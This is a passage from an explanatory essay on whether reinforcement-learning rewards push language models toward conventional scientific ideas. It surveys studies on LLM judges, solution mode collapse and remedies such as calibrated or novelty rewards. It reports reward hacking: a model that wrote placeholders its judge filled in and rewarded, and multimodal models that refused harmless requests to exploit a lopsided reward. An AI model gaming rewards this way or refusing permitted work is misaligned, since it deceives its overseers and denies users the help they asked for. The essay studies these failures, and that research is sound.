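The comparison also matters only if the model can choose between the two claims. Training like that of Gunjal and colleagues scores each answer against other answers to the same question. A textbook fact can't outscore the others if the question rules it out, for instance by asking for the effect of a particular untested salt. The pull towards convention should be strongest on open-ended requests, where a safe answer is acceptable.

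### If the judge guesses instead

A judge that doesn't abstain can cause the opposite fault. Suppose it guesses on the 90% of new claims it can't assess, and accepts 90% of those that are well written. A polished invention that is always false then earns

0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.62

When the judge guesses, it accepts a true but clumsily written claim half the time, and the claim earns only 0.10. Training on these rewards would make a model less conventional, but its new claims would be persuasive rather than true.

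Actual judges do reward features other than truth. *RLAR* (2026) reports that models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than models trained partly on rule-based rewards. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a model to propose research ideas, using a judge that compared each proposal with the abstract of a published paper. The model began to write placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea during its reasoning, found that it matched the abstract it had just read, and gave full reward.

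*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports both faults in models that work with images as well as text. Models exploited a lopsided reward by refusing harmless or ambiguous requests. When given a bonus for evidence, they mentioned visual details without really basing them on the image.

### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

The largest study of whether AI ideas are conventional is a survey of scientists. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, also titled *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, started with 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the research puzzle and background from each preprint, and 26 models, including o3-mini, proposed hypotheses without access to the authors' own. The researchers asked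 the preprints' authors to rate five of these hypotheses each, chosen to differ clearly from one another. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to adopt the idea.

The researchers measured how varied the ideas were by comparing the meanings of hypotheses that different models had written for the same paper. Nineteen models that answer without extended reasoning produced similar ideas. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, differed more from one another and from the human authors. But every model proposed null hypotheses, which state that there is no effect or difference, less often than the authors did. Searching the web didn't close this gap.

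The scientists were conservative too. They preferred ideas that resembled their own, even though they rated those ideas less novel. A hypothesis's rated probability affected their willingness to adopt it about two and a half times as much as its novelty or feasibility did. So a developer who replaced an AI judge's opinions with these scientists' preferences might not get bolder ideas.

AI judges predicted the scientists' ratings poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a version of o4-mini that searches the literature rated the same hypotheses, and no correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.35. When the researchers turned the scores into choices between pairs of ideas, o4-mini agreed with the scientists about novelty only 43% of the time. That figure depends heavily on the method, because near-identical scores rarely produce a clear winner. When o4-mini compared two ideas directly,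 it agreed 61% of the time, although the direct comparisons changed with rewordings that should have made no difference.

Conference reviewers comparing papers agree with one another at the same rate, 61%. This is only a rough benchmark because they were judging finished papers rather than hypotheses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the scientists' ratings reached 69% for novelty in biology and 64% in social science.

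Bao and colleagues also analysed almost 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of the medical papers and 77% of the social science papers had no null claim in their abstracts. This share had been falling but rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, more sharply in medicine, where researchers use AI more. The range of topics in medicine also expanded at first and then shrank.

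None of this shows that reward design is the cause. The 26 models differ in size, training text and other ways, and the survey doesn't compare any model before and after a change of reward. The difference between the two groups of models even suggests the opposite, since developers train reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 heavily on problems with checkable answers. The evidence from published papers rests mainly on timing, and other changes in research or publishing after 2022 could have contributed to the trend.

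Bao and colleagues themselves blame the training text. Journals publish few null results, so the training text contains few of them. A model could acquire that tendency before it received any reward.

### Fewer ways to be right

Comparisons of the same model before and after training are better evidence. Many measure how often at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. Suppose training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 50% to 90% on one problem and lowers it from 2% to 0% on a harder one.

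| | One attempt | At least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The figures are averages over the two problems. The trained model is more reliable, but it has lost the only method that solves the harder one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found this pattern on several mathematics tests. Models trained with verifiable rewards did better than the original models when both had a few attempts at each problem, but worse when both had tens or hundreds.

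Later results mostly agree, though some rest on little data. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points, but its rate with 64 attempts fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The last two figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites earlier work in which at most 1% of the problems on two mathematics tests were solvable only by the trained model. It also cites experiments in which spurious rewards reproduced much of the improvement. If those experiments hold up, the narrowing may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from checkable rewards.

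Formal proof is an exception. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) reports that the original version of one model proved no theorems in Lean however many attempts it had, so it could never overtake the trained version. With hundreds of attempts at an ordinary maths question, an untrained model can sometimes reach the right number by luck or faulty reasoning, but Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Training other than reinforcement learning may also have contributed to the prover's ability.

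*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the most relevant of these results for new science. Training reduced the variety of a model's final answers even on questions it had not solved. A model loses little by settling on one answer when that answer is right, but if it settles on one for a question it can't yet solve, it stops trying alternatives that might have worked.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured variety separately from accuracy. They used five kinds of problem that have several correct solutions, such as colouring the points of a network so that linked points differ. A program checks each answer and also identifies which solution it is. The measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions:

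diversity = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + …)

where each q is one solution's share of the correct answers. Two equally common solutions give 0.5, and a 90–10 split gives 0.18.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with three versions of reinforcement learning on each of five kinds of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After one version of the training, it did so for only 22.

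The cause is a feedback loop. Every correct solution earns the same reward, but the model produces some solutions more often, so training reinforces those more. A solution can earn a reward only if it appears among the model's attempts. With sixteen attempts per question, a solution the model gives 2% of the time has a 28% chance of appearing at least once. If its frequency falls to 0.2%, that chance falls to 3%.

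Leading models are also repetitive. Seven of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, solved 99.1% of the easier problems with an average diversity of 0.23. The most varied model with fewer than 2 billion parameters scored 0.57 but got only 27% right. These figures can't show what made the leading models repetitive, because nobody outside the companies can test them before their reinforcement learning. d'Aliberti and colleagues found that different models settle on different solutions, so two models together cover more solutions than one does. This may explain how reasoning models in the survey could differ from one another even if each repeats itself.

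One experiment found almost no loss of variety. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) trained models on open-ended writing, using rules derived from good reference answers. It measured how much five answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording, where lower overlap means more variety. The score was 24.0 after this training, 23.9 after training with a learned reward model and 23.7 for the original model. The comparison with the learned reward model is useful because that reward isn't a mechanical check. However, answers can express the same idea in different words, so the measure might miss the kind of narrowing that d'Aliberti and colleagues found.

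A model can also become repetitive without becoming conventional. If it always gives the same colouring, that choice doesn't reflect anyone's opinion about colourings, and it could equally well be an unusual solution that was slightly more common in the model's output at the start. In science, though, the most common idea in a model's output is likely to be common in its training text too, so the same feedback loop would usually favour convention.

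### Do factuality rewards make answers vaguer?

A model can raise its share of true claims by learning more or by making safer claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) tested several rewards for long factual answers. With a reward for factual precision alone, the trained model's answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's, partly because some facts were irrelevant to the question. A second version of the reward did worse, at 36.9%. Those answers appeared more precise and detailed because they contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

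Adding a reward for relevance largely fixed this. The trained model then won 54.4% of comparisons, while precision rose by 23.1 percentage points and the amount of detail by 23%. The relevance reward makes it harder for the model to get reward for a safe fact that doesn't answer the question. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with new claims, because factual precision can only be measured on claims that someone can check.

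These answers became more general but not shorter. Verifiable rewards don't reliably teach models to abstain either, since they reduced abstention in the model family Kirichenko and colleagues examined.

### Training models to propose ideas

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for ideas that worked, without relying on a judge's opinion. Their system turned each idea into code and ran it. In one task, the ideas had to improve a 25-minute training run for a small language model. The reward was 1 divided by the final loss (a measure of the small model's prediction errors), or 0 if the code failed to run.

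The idea generator, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, wrote 128 ideas in each round. Over 68 rounds, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best reward in each round showed no clear upward trend. Two simple ideas made up 51 of the 128 at the start and 119 at the end. One replaced a standard component with a similar one, and the other averaged the small model's weights over its training. The generator's reasoning also became much shorter. The researchers suggest that this was because longer reasoning led to complex ideas that often failed to run.

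The scale of the reward probably explains much of this. The unmodified code has a loss of 3.255, so an idea that changes nothing earns about 0.307. The best recipe found in the study, by any method, has a loss of 3.141 and earns about 0.318. Matching that recipe therefore adds only 0.011, while a failed run loses 0.307. A bold idea that good would have to run successfully more than 96% of the time to earn more, on average, than leaving the code unchanged.

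In a second task, the reward was a model's accuracy on mathematics problems, and success was rewarded more than in the first. The unmodified code scored 0.48 and the best idea in the study scored 0.694, so a bold idea with that score only had to run about 70% of the time to match the unmodified code on average. The average reward still rose in this task too, from 0.253 to 0.343, without a clear improvement in the best result, so the scale of the reward doesn't fully explain the pattern.

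Si and colleagues also tried evolutionary search, which keeps the ideas that beat the unmodified code and asks a model for variants of them and for new ideas. A failed idea wastes one run but doesn't make the model more cautious. The search raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the first task, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed level of performance from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the human record is 2.1 minutes. The search used stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. The best mathematics result also owed a lot to careful tuning, so a high score doesn't necessarily come from a novel idea.

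A result from Salimi and colleagues seems to contradict the argument. After finding the placeholder trick, they built a stricter judge in which two copies of a model discuss each proposal and a third decides. A proposal earned 1 if its method matched the central idea of an accepted conference paper, and 0 otherwise. On 177 expert-labelled examples, the judge had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.30, so it accepted no false matches but missed 70% of the real ones.

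Experts then rated ideas for 30 open research questions on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written them:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 2.83 | 3.43 |
| Feasibility | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Effectiveness | 2.93 | 3.38 |

A model rewarded for matching recorded answers thus produced ideas that experts rated as more novel. But the comparison favours the trained model, which wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it rated most novel. The table of results lists no such selection for the original model. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because in a separate test with an AI judge, training alone raised the novelty score from 3.77 to 4.14, and adding selection raised it to 4.28, although AI judges are poor at rating novelty.

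The choice of target papers may explain why this reward didn't simply reinforce what the model already tended to produce. The researchers removed papers that had appeared before the model's training data ended, so it couldn't match the remaining ones from memory. But a good idea that differed from the target paper still received no reward. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may favour proposals that resemble well-known work over ones that would change a field. A model could learn to write ideas that are newer than its previous ones but typical of an accepted conference paper.

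### Overturning an accepted conjecture

Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample to the argument. In 2021, the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner used reinforcement learning to try to disprove published conjectures about graphs, which are networks of points and links. According to one conjecture, the sum of two properties of any connected graph with n points could never be less than √(n − 1) + 1. A small neural network built graphs, a program calculated each graph's sum, and the network trained on the graphs with the lowest sums. It eventually built a 19-point graph that disproved the conjecture.

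The reward depended only on the calculation, so it didn't matter how many mathematicians believed the conjecture. Failed attempts also took little compute. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, ten million attempts will produce about ten successes. Because the network learned only from its best graphs, many failures didn't push it towards safe graphs.

Unlike a language model, Wagner's network wasn't trained on any mathematical writing, so it had no learned bias toward conventional opinions. The recent Lean-checked results show that language models can produce new mathematics when a checker can confirm it, although a new proof doesn't have to contradict prevailing opinion.

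Rewarding only checkable claims therefore doesn't make a model conventional where a radical claim is as easy to check as an ordinary one. In the opening example, the new salt loses mainly because a judge can assess it only 10% of the time. A developer who rewards only checkable claims might get a model that is bold in mathematics and cautious in biology. The model might also steer open-ended work towards whatever a program can check.

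### Do the proposed remedies work?

One proposal is to reward a model for stating calibrated probabilities, so that it can make a risky claim without overstating its confidence. The usual formula, the negative Brier score, doesn't encourage risky claims if the model can choose what to claim. If its probabilities are honest, the model can expect a reward of −0.02 for the textbook claim at 98% and −0.24 for the claim about the new salt at 40%. It therefore still does better with the textbook claim, and would do better still by making no claim.

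The formula works better if it compares the model with a forecast that experts made beforehand:

reward = (expert forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

Suppose the experts gave the salt a 10% chance and the true chance is 40%. A model that says 40% has an expected reward of 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09. On the textbook claim, the model and the experts both say 98%, so the reward is 0. Only well-founded disagreement earns a reward, and it still earns more than saying nothing even if only a tenth of the predictions are ever tested. But good expert forecasts are hard to get for thousands of claims. If the experts are careless about obscure ones, a model can earn rewards by correcting them on questions that nobody cares about.

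The developer could also delay the reward until more evidence exists. Suppose the share of new claims that someone can assess rises from 10% to 60% after five years. If a true new claim is worth 20, its expected reward rises from 0.74 to 4.44, well above the textbook's 0.912. But if it is worth only 1, the expected reward falls from −0.02 to −0.12, because the extra evidence refutes more claims than it confirms. Delay therefore encourages discovery only if the developer also values discoveries highly. Salimi and colleagues avoided the wait by using existing papers that the model hadn't read. But their collection contained only accepted papers, so it had no examples of promising ideas that later failed.

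A developer can also reward novelty directly, but the timing matters. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the reward for any new claim, true or not. The new salt then earns 0.98, and a completely false invention earns 0.90, almost as much as a textbook fact. If the judge adds the bonus only after someone has confirmed the claim, the invention earns −0.10. The second rule is safer, but it again rewards only the new claims that someone can check.

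There is little evidence that novelty bonuses work in science. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) describes training methods that favour original and varied answers. These often do well in storytelling but struggle in science, where an idea also has to be sound. Si and colleagues tried penalising ideas that were too similar to one another and saw no clear benefit early in training, though they stopped the experiment soon afterwards. Novelty bonuses also depend on the judge recognising novelty, and judges in RQ-Bench often preferred narrow variations on existing work.

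Other remedies are meant to preserve variety instead of rewarding novelty. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one example of each correct solution a model finds and keep training the model on all the examples equally. With a small Qwen model, this raised the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by 90% compared with a standard method and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. The method can't preserve a solution the model never found, and it needs a check to decide which examples to store.

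*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes scaling rewards by the inverse of each outcome's probability. A correct solution that a model gives 80% of the time would get a reward of 1.25, and one that it gives 5% of the time would get 20. Both solutions would then get the same reinforcement overall.

*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) changes the penalty that developers often apply when a model drifts from its original version. The usual penalty mainly discourages answers that the original would rarely have given. The paper's alternative discourages the model from losing answers that the original gave. This can preserve old ideas, but it doesn't encourage ideas that the original never had.

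*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) studies rewarding a model for the best of several attempts, which makes risk more attractive. Suppose a safe idea always earns a reward of 1, while a bold one has a 10% chance of earning 5 and otherwise earns nothing. The safe idea earns twice as much on average, but the best of eight safe ideas still earns 1, while the best of eight bold ones earns about 2.85 on average. This suits research, where one success can outweigh many failures, as long as there is a reliable way to identify the success. An uninformed judge choosing among eight claims may instead pick the most persuasive false one.

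Criteria about method avoid the problem of unassessable claims more directly. If a judge can assess how well a model plans to test the new salt, the model can be rewarded before anyone knows whether the salt works. But this depends on how well the judge can tell sound plans from unsound ones. If approval scores +1 and rejection −1, a sound plan would receive 0.84 on average and an unsound one 0.48, based on the average approval rates that Ho and colleagues measured. Training would favour sound plans, but weakly, and a model could exploit the judge's blind spots as it can with any other rubric.

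Method criteria could also help with the missing null hypotheses. A plan to test whether the salt has no effect can be as sound as a plan to test whether it raises efficiency, so a judge that grades only the method has no basis for scoring the positive version higher. A developer can check this by having the judge grade both versions of the same plan.
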